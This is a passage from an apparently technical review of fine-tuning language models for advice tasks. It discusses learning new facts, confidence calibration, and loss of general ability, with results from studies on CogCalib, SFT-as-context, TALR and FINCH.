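Results with larger models are weaker. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* also cites a 70-billion-parameter model that recalled 62.7% of facts after continued pretraining on encyclopedia-style documents with elaborate rewriting. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes using rewritten factual text in continued pretraining of a 235-billion-parameter model. When its developers moved to longer runs with a much larger collection of documents, factual scores did not rise as expected and were sometimes lower than after shorter runs. They responded by rewriting more of the documents.

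Developers of specialist models differ on whether continued pretraining is worthwhile. Intern-S1's developers used 5 trillion tokens for it, while Google did none on text for MedGemma, so MedGemma's small lead over Gemma 3 is not evidence against the method. Jeong and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They found ties in performance between medical models and the general models they were built from, although most of the medical models were trained on articles that were probably already in the general models' training data.

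### Training on half-known facts

A developer can also improve a model's factual answers without teaching it anything entirely new. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort about 169,000 factual questions, and trained two models on the half-known ones. They then sorted the questions again and ran a second round of training on those that were now half-known, plus some that each model had fully mastered.

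| Model | Half-known examples, first round | Untuned | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 36,897 | 29.9% | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42,400 | 31.6% | 39.2% | 39.6% |

Li and colleagues thought the first round might also help the model work out facts that were not in its training data. Some weakly known and unknown facts did become half-known, but when the researchers retested the untuned Qwen model, more than three quarters as many changed category. Stronger evidence is that about 3,600 of these facts became highly known, which never happened in the retest. Most of them had been weakly known, so the model already had some trace of the answer. Accuracy on unknown facts in the test set was only about 2% after both rounds. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from knowledge that the parent model could already produce some of the time.

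### With a few hundred or a few thousand expert answers

A few thousand tutoring replies are enough to change how a model responds. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, the model learned the format of the answers within one or two passes through the training data, well before it learned the new facts. Training on the tutoring replies could therefore teach a model to ask about the deadline first. Supporters of fine-tuning have demonstrated this kind of change most convincingly.

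The same collection is far too small to teach a field's facts reliably, and training on facts that the parent model lacks can make it less accurate on others. Before training, the developer should identify these facts by questioning the parent model, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Checking 1,000 facts by their method takes 170,000 short answers, which is practical for a small model. Advice is harder to sort than one-fact answers because a single reply may contain both claims the parent model has learned and claims it hasn't. They did not test their method on longer text.

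Once the developer has found the facts the model does not know, the simplest course is to move them from the training answers to documents for retrieval. Facts the model partly knows are worth keeping in the training answers. Training should stop when accuracy on a separate set of known facts starts to fall, even if the model has not yet learned every example. The last examples a model learns tend to be those with unknown facts, so a low loss on the training answers is a poor target.

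Another option is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the questions were unknown, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 refusals per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the original answers. For an adviser that can refer students to the registrar, having far fewer wrong answers might reasonably justify having fewer right ones.

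If the facts must be in the model's weights, for example because the system cannot search documents, the developer needs many rewrites of each fact and a test for damage to older knowledge. Tang and colleagues used 200 passages totaling about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short student handbook. Teaching a handbook of that length by their method would require generating and training on 120 million tokens.

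## Whether fine-tuning makes models overconfident

If an adviser gives the student with the failed midterm the wrong drop deadline, the harm depends partly on how sure the adviser sounds. The student might check a hesitant answer on the registrar's website, but trust a confident one and miss her chance to withdraw. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a tuned model is right and whether its confidence helps users decide what to check.

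### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins that each cover ten percentage points. In each bin they take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

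ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

Suppose a parent model answers 100 exam questions, each with 65% confidence, and gets 60 right. After fine-tuning, it gets 70 right but gives every answer with 95% confidence.

| | Parent model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
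| Confidence in each answer | 65% | 95% |
| ECE | 5 points | 25 points |
| Errors its confidence would lead a user to expect | 35 | 5 |
| Actual errors | 40 | 30 |
| Brier score | 0.243 | 0.273 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, so the tuned model does worse even though it gets ten more answers right. A clinician who checks every answer should still prefer the tuned model. One who checks only answers below 90% confidence would check all of the parent's answers but none of the tuned model's, and so would miss the tuned model's 30 errors.

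Each model in the example gives all its answers the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help a user find the errors. Discrimination is the extent to which a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, both models have an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A model can be well calibrated and still not discriminate. If the tuned model gave every answer 70% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its AUC would still be 0.5.

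Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. Temperature scaling makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme by dividing its raw output scores by one number, chosen on separate questions. This doesn't change the model's preferred answer. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error from two overconfident open-weight models. But letting models skip the questions they were least sure of helped substantially only when the model was already accurate.

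ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* describes a model tuned with a penalty on high confidence. Its average confidence stayed at 0.84 while its F1 score, a measure of how accurately it extracted information, rose from 0.819 to 0.986. Its ECE rose because it had become underconfident.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

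On a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it gives to the token for its chosen option. For a longer answer, they usually combine the probabilities of all the tokens, which mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model might have no uncertainty about the deadline for dropping a course but split its probability between several ways of starting the sentence.

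Developers who cannot see these probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. People reading the advice usually see neither figure and have to judge the model's confidence from its wording, such as "the deadline is" or "the deadline may be".

These kinds of confidence can differ. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared token probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 questions from US medical exams. Token probabilities had better (lower) Brier scores for every model, although the scores for GPT-4o were close, at 0.09 and 0.10.

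The tone of a model's explanation can hide how confident the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured people's confidence in a model's answers after they read its explanations. In one experiment, the model's confidence had an ECE of 0.104 and an AUC of 0.751, while the readers' confidence had an ECE of 0.264 and an AUC of 0.589. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, the readers' ECE fell to 0.150 and their AUC rose to 0.694.

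Users do not correct for a model's overconfidence very well. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people reasoning questions, then let them revise their answers after seeing a general model's answers. Participants' accuracy improved by about 6 to 7 points, but their overconfidence doubled from about 4 points, and nearly tripled when they also saw the model's stated confidence.

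### General models before specialist training

Assistant models are often overconfident even before a developer fine-tunes them. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pretrained models with their assistant versions on general-knowledge exams. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model gave to the four answer options.

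| Model | Accuracy, pretrained → assistant | ECE, pretrained → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 → 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 → 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 → 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 24.5 points |

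Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Most of the loss of calibration came from the assistant training, though formatting the question as a chat added to it. A study that compared a medical assistant with a raw pretrained model could therefore attribute the loss to the medical data, even though any assistant training would have caused it.

Preference training is one possible cause of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues showing that the models that score answers during this training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models expressed more confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Presenting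 the model's answer as the user's before asking improved calibration without any training.

*Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (Hanss, 2025) tested three general models on 150 multiple-choice questions from a book for doctors preparing for their specialist exam. The models rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to answer each question well. In separate prompts, they answered each question ten times.

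| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on first attempt | 58.0% | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| Average stated confidence when right | 72.8 | 30.8 | 82.0 |
| Average stated confidence when wrong | 70.9 | 24.1 | 81.8 |
| Right answers that stayed the same all ten times | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong answers that stayed the same all ten times | 0% | 25% | 26% |

GPT-4o's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but its confidence was almost identical for right and wrong answers, which makes it useless for finding errors. GPT-4 was severely underconfident, and its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. For GPT-3.5, the relationship between confidence and correctness was weak, but it is negative in the abstract and positive in the detailed results.

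Repeating the question was much more informative. Going by the percentages, GPT-4o never changed its answer on about 112 of the questions and got about 95% of those right, compared with only about 63% of the other 38. The models saw their previous answers when they tried again, which may have affected how often they changed them. All three models are now old, and none had special training in psychiatry.

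The prompt can also change a model's stated confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B stated higher confidence when told to act as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. Developers often tell a model in the prompt that it is an experienced counsellor or doctor, so in a fair comparison of confidence, the tuned model and its parent should get the same instruction.

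Xu and colleagues also asked the models how many of ten questions they could answer, separately from asking for the answers. This cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on expert-level chemistry from 48.5 to 16.1 points, but raised Llama 3 70B's ECE on college biology, where that model was already well calibrated, from 1.4 to 17.1.

### Training on what the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested how training data affects calibration. They used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort elementary science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known questions, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each.

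Calibration worsened as the amount of known data in a set increased. Replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones increased the expected calibration error (ECE). Accuracy showed no regular pattern across the six sets.

The reason became clearer when the researchers tracked the models during training. For the model trained only on known data, accuracy on the test questions levelled off around step 200, but confidence kept rising. For the model trained only on unknown data, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the model trained on known data had an average confidence above 85% on both its right and wrong answers. Its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown data.

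The loss function helps explain how fine-tuning can make a model overconfident. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70%, the loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. At 95%, the loss is 0.05. Training therefore keeps pushing the probability up long after the model has the answer right. These further steps make few new answers correct, but they teach the model to concentrate its probability on one option, including on test questions it gets wrong.

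Wang and colleagues found the same effect of known data in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and also on a set of medical questions that required written answers. They did not test any model with more than 13 billion parameters.

#### Why this does not contradict the finding about new facts

Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts made a model give more false answers. This is compatible with the finding that unknown data improves calibration, because a model can be wrong more often and still be better calibrated. For example, a model trained on unknown facts might get 26 of 100 questions right at 30% confidence, for an ECE of 4 points. Trained on known facts, it might get 43 right at 75% confidence, for an ECE of 32 points. It would then be more accurate, but its confidence would be a less reliable guide to when to trust its answers.

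The studies also tested different things. Gekhman and colleagues tested recall of old facts, while Wang and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions that need some reasoning.

Adding unfamiliar facts to a training set would therefore be a bad way to reduce an adviser model's overconfidence. Removing familiar ones isn't reliable either. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the familiar examples, calibration improved on one set of science questions and got worse on another. A developer who tries to protect accuracy by training mainly on facts the parent model already gets right should expect confidence to rise, and should track ECE on separate questions. Stopping training when accuracy levels off would probably prevent some of the increase.

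#### CogCalib

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, keeps both kinds of data but treats them differently. The model first trains briefly to learn the format of the answers, so that unfamiliar wording does not look like missing knowledge. The program then checks the loss on each training example. A loss below a threshold means the model probably knows the answer. The program regularly resets this threshold using a separate sample of questions, choosing the value that best separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

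The program trains on unknown examples in the ordinary way, but for known examples it adds a penalty that limits confidence. One version uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over the alternatives. The table compares this version with ordinary SFT on Llama 3 8B, with the model tuned separately for each test.

| Test | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, SFT | ECE, SFT with temperature scaling | ECE, CogCalib |
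|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 84.8% | 85.6% | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 81.4% | 81.6% | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande, small set) | 78.0% | 80.1% | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 90.1% | 90.2% | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

CogCalib reduced ECE by an average of 57% in Llama 3 8B compared with ordinary SFT. It also helped outside the training field. After tuning on elementary science, the model trained with ordinary SFT had an ECE of 23.4 points on psychology questions, while the CogCalib versions ranged from 9.5 to 14.8. That is a large improvement, though even 9.5 points is a substantial error. The 57% figure does not measure how well calibrated the parent model was before tuning.

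### Medical models

Medical models show no consistent change in calibration. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the models had to choose the correct definition of a term from a patient's record. In the other, they had to decide whether a word in the record was jargon that a layperson would not understand.

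UltraMedical was more overconfident and less accurate than the general model on both tasks. It scored 74.1% on definitions, compared with 76.1% for the general model, and 53.1% on identifying jargon, compared with 58.8%. In the jargon task, it was wrong on 368 items that the general model got right, and in 367 of those it labelled an ordinary word as jargon. On these 368 items, its average preference for the wrong answer was equivalent to about 95% confidence. On the items where only the general model was wrong, the general model's average preference for the wrong answer was equivalent to about 84% confidence.

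Keng and Sun traced part of the problem to a few components that both models shared but that influenced UltraMedical's answers more. Turning these components down raised its accuracy on the jargon task by 3 points. Medical training may therefore have made the model too quick to treat clinical text as technical. The researchers caution that they couldn't separate the effect of medical data from that of other details of UltraMedical's training.

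*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found a larger gap on questions about medical images. A medical version of LLaVA had an average ECE of 44.3 points, compared with 27.7 for the general model Molmo-7B. The two models come from different families, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tuning.

Evidence in the other direction has the same weakness. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether simple medical statements were true. The medical models Meditron 7B and Me-LLaMA 13B were better calibrated than general models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, but were still overconfident at some confidence levels. The researchers did not test the models that Meditron and Me-LLaMA were built from, and Me-LLaMA was several times larger than some of the general models.

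Some of a fine-tuned model's poor calibration may come from its base model. *BioMistral* (2024) reports that a medical model and its base model were both worse calibrated than other open medical models. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) also found a mismatch between confidence and accuracy in both general and medical models.

### Confidence scores shift during training

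Developers sometimes use a confidence score to decide which answers a human should check. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested whether such scores remain useful after SFT. It covered six models, from early ones such as BART to Qwen2.5 14B, tuned for translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. The 12 scores it tested were based on token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or both, giving 216 combinations of model, task and score.

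The researchers discarded answers in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, and measured how good the remaining answers were. This tests how well confidence ranks the answers, so it is closer to discrimination than to ECE, although the paper calls it calibration. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one.

After SFT, the ranking got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the losses and 47 of the gains. The ranking result fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next, so a confidence threshold chosen for one saved copy of a model may not work for the next.

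The overall results were mixed, but confidence scores based on token probabilities tended to rise even when the answers did not improve. With Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose without an increase in quality in 45% of the changes between passes, and both rose in only 8%. Confidence scores based on agreement between answers more often became too low.

The researchers suggest that a model may give high probability to text that resembles its training examples, and they found a weak relationship of this kind in some tests. A tutoring model could therefore give high probability to a reply in the style of its training transcripts even when the reply contains the wrong date.

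### Training a model to state its confidence

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration when the examples teach a model how confident to be. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B this way in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*.

The model first answered each training question ten times. The researchers recorded its most common answer and how many of the ten attempts gave that answer. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were correct and used that rate as the target confidence. For example, if answers given nine times out of ten were correct 70% of the time, the target would be about 0.70. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to give its most common answer along with the target confidence.

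The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results after training on a mixture of academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. The last three tests covered material outside that training.

| Test | ECE before → after | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Academic questions | 61 → 4 points | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 75 → 6 points | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| Trivia | 42 → 8 points | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Medical questions | 23 → 18 points | 0.71 → 0.75 |
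| Legal questions | 33 → 20 points | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions | 10 → 18 points | 0.67 → 0.73 |

Accuracy hardly changed, as expected when a model trains on its own answers. Calibration and discrimination both improved on medical and legal questions, but by much less than in the training fields. On questions about common misconceptions, discrimination improved but calibration got worse.

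Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks lowered the medical and legal ECE further, to 15 points each. On common misconceptions, ECE was 13 points, still above its original level.

This method needs questions with known answers. When the researchers used the level of agreement as the target without checking it against accuracy, ECE in the training fields was between 25 and 40 points. A model may recommend dropping the statistics course ten times out of ten, but there is no answer key for checking how often such recommendations are right.

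*ConfTuner* (2025) describes another way to train a model's stated confidence, using a version of the Brier score as the loss. If a model is right 70% of the time, its expected Brier score is 0.21 when it states 70% and 0.27 when it states 95%. Training minimises the score, so it favours stating 70%. *ConfTuner* leaves open how far this would extend to complex conversations.

Both methods show that fine-tuning need not make models overconfident. But Steyvers and colleagues did not train their models on professional advice. A developer who later trained such a model on tutoring or counselling replies would need to check that this did not undo the improvement.

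### Free-form advice

No published study appears to have tested the calibration of a fine-tuned counselling or tutoring model giving free-form advice. The nearest work concerns general models or covers only part of the problem. *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (2026) warns that models often sound too sure to be used as tutors, but it studies biased feedback. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes subjective advice.

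*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* comes closer, because it tested general models on explaining radiology to patients. The models' ratings of their own certainty barely correlated with accuracy (0.124 at most). Among the answers with the lowest accuracy score, they presented 88.4% with high confidence. That share was 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of model mattered a good deal.

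Training on expert replies could make this problem worse. A tutor who knows the course has good reason to write "the deadline is Friday" without qualification. A model trained on many such replies may learn the direct tone without having the tutor's knowledge. Shorter replies also leave less room to mention doubt. Nobody seems to have tested whether fine-tuning reduces hedging faster than it reduces errors in tutoring or counselling models.

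A test could split each reply into claims. Graders could check the deadline and the weight of the final exam against university records, while other readers rated how certain each claim sounded. Experienced tutors could give their own recommendations on whether to drop the course, and a well-calibrated adviser would sound less certain where the tutors disagreed. The parent model would need to answer the same students for comparison.

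## Whether loss of general ability can be avoided

A tuned model also gets requests that its training examples did not cover. The student who failed her midterm might write in Spanish, or ask what mark she needs on the final exam to pass the course. The parent model could probably handle both. If training on tutors' replies weakens these abilities, the tuned model may help her less than the parent model would, even though it has learned to ask about the drop deadline.

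### Why training on one field disturbs others

Because a model uses the same weights for every subject, a training step on tutoring can help or harm its other abilities. Let g_new be the gradient for a tutoring example and g_old the gradient for something the parent model already does well, such as a sentence in Spanish. One step with learning rate η changes the loss on the Spanish sentence by roughly

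change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

A training step on tutoring replies improves the model's Spanish if the gradients for tutoring and Spanish point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions. During pretraining, later steps repair most of the damage from earlier ones because the text covers Spanish, arithmetic and thousands of other subjects. But English tutoring replies contain nothing that would repair the model's Spanish.

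The subject of the training data is a poor guide to where a model will lose ability. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on worked maths problems and tested it in 14 subject areas. Scores fell in all of them, even slightly in maths. The drop was about 12% in engineering and more than 5% in physics and chemistry, but only 0.6% in psychology.

### A nutrition adviser that lost its languages

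Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show how forgetting can affect an advice service. They trained three small open-weight models (Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to estimate the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a meal from its description, using ten passes through 40,000 English descriptions. The table gives averages for the three models. Its last column gives results for a remedy in which the parent model reads the tuned model's answer before writing its own.

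| Test | Parent model | Tuned model | Parent reading the tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimates, English descriptions | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Error in estimates, other languages | 85.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| Replies in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |
| Recognises that a message is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

The error is the average distance from the true value across the four quantities. It mixes grams with kilocalories, so energy probably accounts for most of it.

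Tuning more than halved the error in nutritional estimates for food described in English, and it also improved estimates for food described in other languages. But the tuned models almost always replied in English, even to users who wrote in another language and might not understand the reply. They also invented nutritional values for messages unrelated to food, and one model gave a carbohydrate figure for "Hello, world!".

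The prompt included instructions to reply in the user's language and to flag messages that were not about food. The tuned models were trained with the same prompt, but every training message was an English description of a meal. The two instructions therefore never affected the correct answer, and the models probably learned to ignore them.

The researchers' software detected failures by searching replies for English phrases such as "contributes about". A parent model that replied in English using other words would have passed, so the parents' scores may be somewhat too high. The tuned models' failures are clear, however, because a reply that contains such a phrase is at least partly in English.

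Tang and colleagues also tested 16 models that other developers had tuned for maths or programming. Across all 19 pairs of parent and tuned models, general ability scores fell by an average of 33.2 points. The maths models improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on a competition exam, but their score for following instructions fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. GuideLM may have lost some of its accuracy through the same kind of forgetting.

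### Why one reply needs both kinds of ability

Professional advice often needs specialist knowledge and general ability in the same reply, so using the tuned model for specialist questions and its parent for everything else may not avoid the loss. *More Than Catastrophic Forgetting* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks a legal question about a private loan at 10% interest. Chinese law limits the rate on such loans to four times a market rate, which is 3.6% in the example, so the limit is 14.4% and the loan is within it. A general model can do the multiplication but may not know the rule. The model tuned for law recited the rule but left out the calculation and the conclusion.

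The student's question has the same structure. Suppose she scored 40% on a midterm worth 30% of the course, and needs 60% overall to pass. She has 12 points so far, so she needs 48 of the remaining 70, or about 69%. An adviser has to know the university's rules, see that a calculation is needed, do it correctly, and explain the result in her language.

Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train a general chat model on questions about Chinese law, then tested it on questions that combined the same law with reasoning or arithmetic. On reasoning questions with two options, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 68.3%. The model's answers to the arithmetic questions became closer in wording to the reference answers, but similarity in wording doesn't measure whether the calculations were right.

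Several methods of reducing forgetting kept the model writing complete chains of reasoning, but its explanations still matched the reference answers poorly. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model must also be able to combine the abilities it keeps with its new knowledge. They changed LoRA so that the added matrices also use earlier words in the text. This brought accuracy on the reasoning questions back to 87.4%, close to the untuned model's score.

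Tang and colleagues measured the problem more directly with maths questions that also set rules for the reply, such as using only lowercase letters. Tuning raised the share of correct answers from 40.6% to 65.0%. But the share of replies that were correct and followed all the rules fell from 21.1% to 15.1%, a decline that a developer who checked only the maths would have missed.

### Letting the parent model write the reply

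Tang and colleagues' remedy requires no further training of either model. The tuned model first answers the question. The parent model then receives the question and that answer, and writes the reply that the user sees. For questions about meals, the parent model is instructed to accept the tuned model's figures unless they contain an obvious error, such as an estimate for a different food.

This kept most of the gain in accuracy and restored nearly all of the general ability (last column of the nutrition table). When the parent read its own first answer instead, its error on English meals was 36.6, slightly worse than before, so the benefit did not come simply from answering twice.

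The method also did better than a perfect selector that always picked the better of the two models' replies would have done. On the maths questions with rules, the selector would have got 27.2% entirely right, while the parent got 30.7% when given the tuned model's answer. The advantage was smaller on programming questions with a similar rule, where the selector would have got 18.7% and the parent got 20.7%.

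This method requires a second answer to every question. For maths and programming, this added at most 13% to the text generated, because the tuned models' first answers were very long. For English meal descriptions, the second answer was about twice as long as the first. The developer also has to run both models. With LoRA, the developer could use one copy of the parent for both answers by switching the added matrices on for the first and off for the second, but the nutrition models had full fine-tuning.

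The final model only has to read text, so it can be one that outsiders cannot tune. On English meals, Gemini 3.5 Flash alone had an error of 17.4 and tuned Qwen3-4B alone had an error of 16.5. Gemini's error fell to 14.1 when it read the tuned Qwen3-4B's answers, so a small specialist can help a much stronger general model. The figures also support doubts about whether specialist training is needed, since Gemini came within a point of the specialist without any training on nutrition.

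### The dispute over learning rates

Tang and colleagues trained their nutrition models at only one learning rate, so a lower rate might have avoided some of the loss of general ability. This remedy is easy to try because it changes one number in the training program, but researchers disagree about how much less the model learns from fine-tuning at a lower rate.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that high learning rates caused most of the severe forgetting reported in earlier work. In one experiment, they trained three models on about 10,000 worked examples of medical calculations, such as finding a patient's stroke risk score from a clinical note, and compared learning rates of one millionth and five millionths. In the table, general ability is the average score for following instructions, school maths and programming.

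| Model | Medical calculation, small rate | Medical calculation, larger rate | General ability, small rate | General ability, larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |

On average, models trained at the small learning rate scored 2.4 points lower on medical calculation and 31 points higher on general ability than those trained at the larger rate. Lin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. They derive an upper limit on how much ability can be lost elsewhere for a fixed improvement in the new field. That limit rises with the size of each training step, so many small steps are safer than a few large ones.

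They acknowledge that a small learning rate did not always prevent the loss and sometimes noticeably limited performance in the new field. To allow higher rates, they propose reducing the influence of tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Their method, TALR, multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the token's probability and τ is a number that the program adjusts during training. At the larger rate, TALR raised average general ability from 38.1% to 50.2% but lowered the medical score from 55.8% to 54.2%.

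This method gives improbable tokens little weight, but they are often the ones the developer wants to teach. With τ at 1, each token's weight equals its probability. In the tutor's reply to the student, "When" would get a weight of 0.02 and "deadline" 0.80, so TALR would do little to teach the new habit of opening with a question. In the medical data, one of the improbable tokens was the number in a conversion factor for opioid doses, which a clinical adviser has to get right.

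#### When the material is new

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested small learning rates on material that the parent models mostly did not know (*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*). The material covered facts about 200 invented authors, undergraduate chemistry, and instruction-following in Galician, a language with relatively little text online. For the small-rate runs, they chose the highest rate that kept the average drop in general test scores below 2 points.

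With a small learning rate, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the invented authors rose from 53.5% to 65.8%, about two fifths of the gain from ordinary SFT, which reached 83.5%. In chemistry, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 56.7%, much closer to the 62.5% reached with ordinary SFT. A small rate therefore still allows the model to learn, but it can seriously limit learning when there are many new facts.

The two teams mean different things by a small learning rate. The lowest rate Prashant and colleagues tried was five millionths, which was Lin and colleagues' larger rate. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical calculations, its general ability ended up much lower at five millionths than at one millionth. Yet the same model lost only 1.5 points on average when Prashant and colleagues trained it on the invented authors at their small rate. The teams used different general tests, so the figures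 are not directly comparable, but a developer can't assume that a rate that was safe in one project will be safe in another.

#### The bound and FINCH

Prashant and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a single step can damage old abilities. The change in an old answer depends on the learning rate and on the sizes of the old and new gradients. If the model's inputs and weights stay within fixed limits, the old gradient cannot exceed some constant, and the new gradient cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the training loss. Together these give

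forgetting per step ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

where L is the loss on the current batch of training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants for the model. When η is small, the first term is the important one. In the tutor's reply, the loss was 3.91 on "When" and 0.22 on "deadline". At the same learning rate, a batch with the first loss could do about four times as much damage as a batch with the second.

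Their schedule, FINCH, keeps this limit roughly constant by setting

η = η_base / √(recent average loss)

with a cap on the rate when the loss becomes very small. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate becomes four times as high. Developers usually do the reverse, with a short warm-up followed by a long decline in the rate. Unlike TALR, FINCH leaves the relative weight of tokens within a batch unchanged, so the model still learns from the hard ones.

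The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on the invented authors. The third column is the average change on four general tests, two of common sense, one of general knowledge and one of following instructions. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. The last column uses the confidence the model stated for its TruthfulQA answers, and a rise in the Brier score is worse.

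| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Change on general tests | Change on TruthfulQA | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned parent | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 points | −13.9 points | +14.7 points |
| SFT with a small rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points | not reported | not reported |
| TALR | 62.5% | −2.5 points | −5.4 points | +12.7 points |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 points | −16.4 points | +14.9 points |
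| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points | −2.6 points | +9.1 points |

FINCH learned the new facts about as well as ordinary SFT and, on average, lost nothing on the general tests. It also did well with Llama 3 8B and on the other two tasks. The average changes in all six combinations of model and task add up to a loss of 61.9 points for ordinary SFT and 3.9 points for FINCH.

FINCH's effect on confidence is less consistent. On the invented authors, it prevented less than half of the damage to the Brier score. After chemistry training, the score worsened by 2.6 points with FINCH and 1.4 with ordinary SFT. More wrong answers also worsen the Brier score, so part of the damage after ordinary SFT reflects the fall in TruthfulQA accuracy rather than overconfidence.

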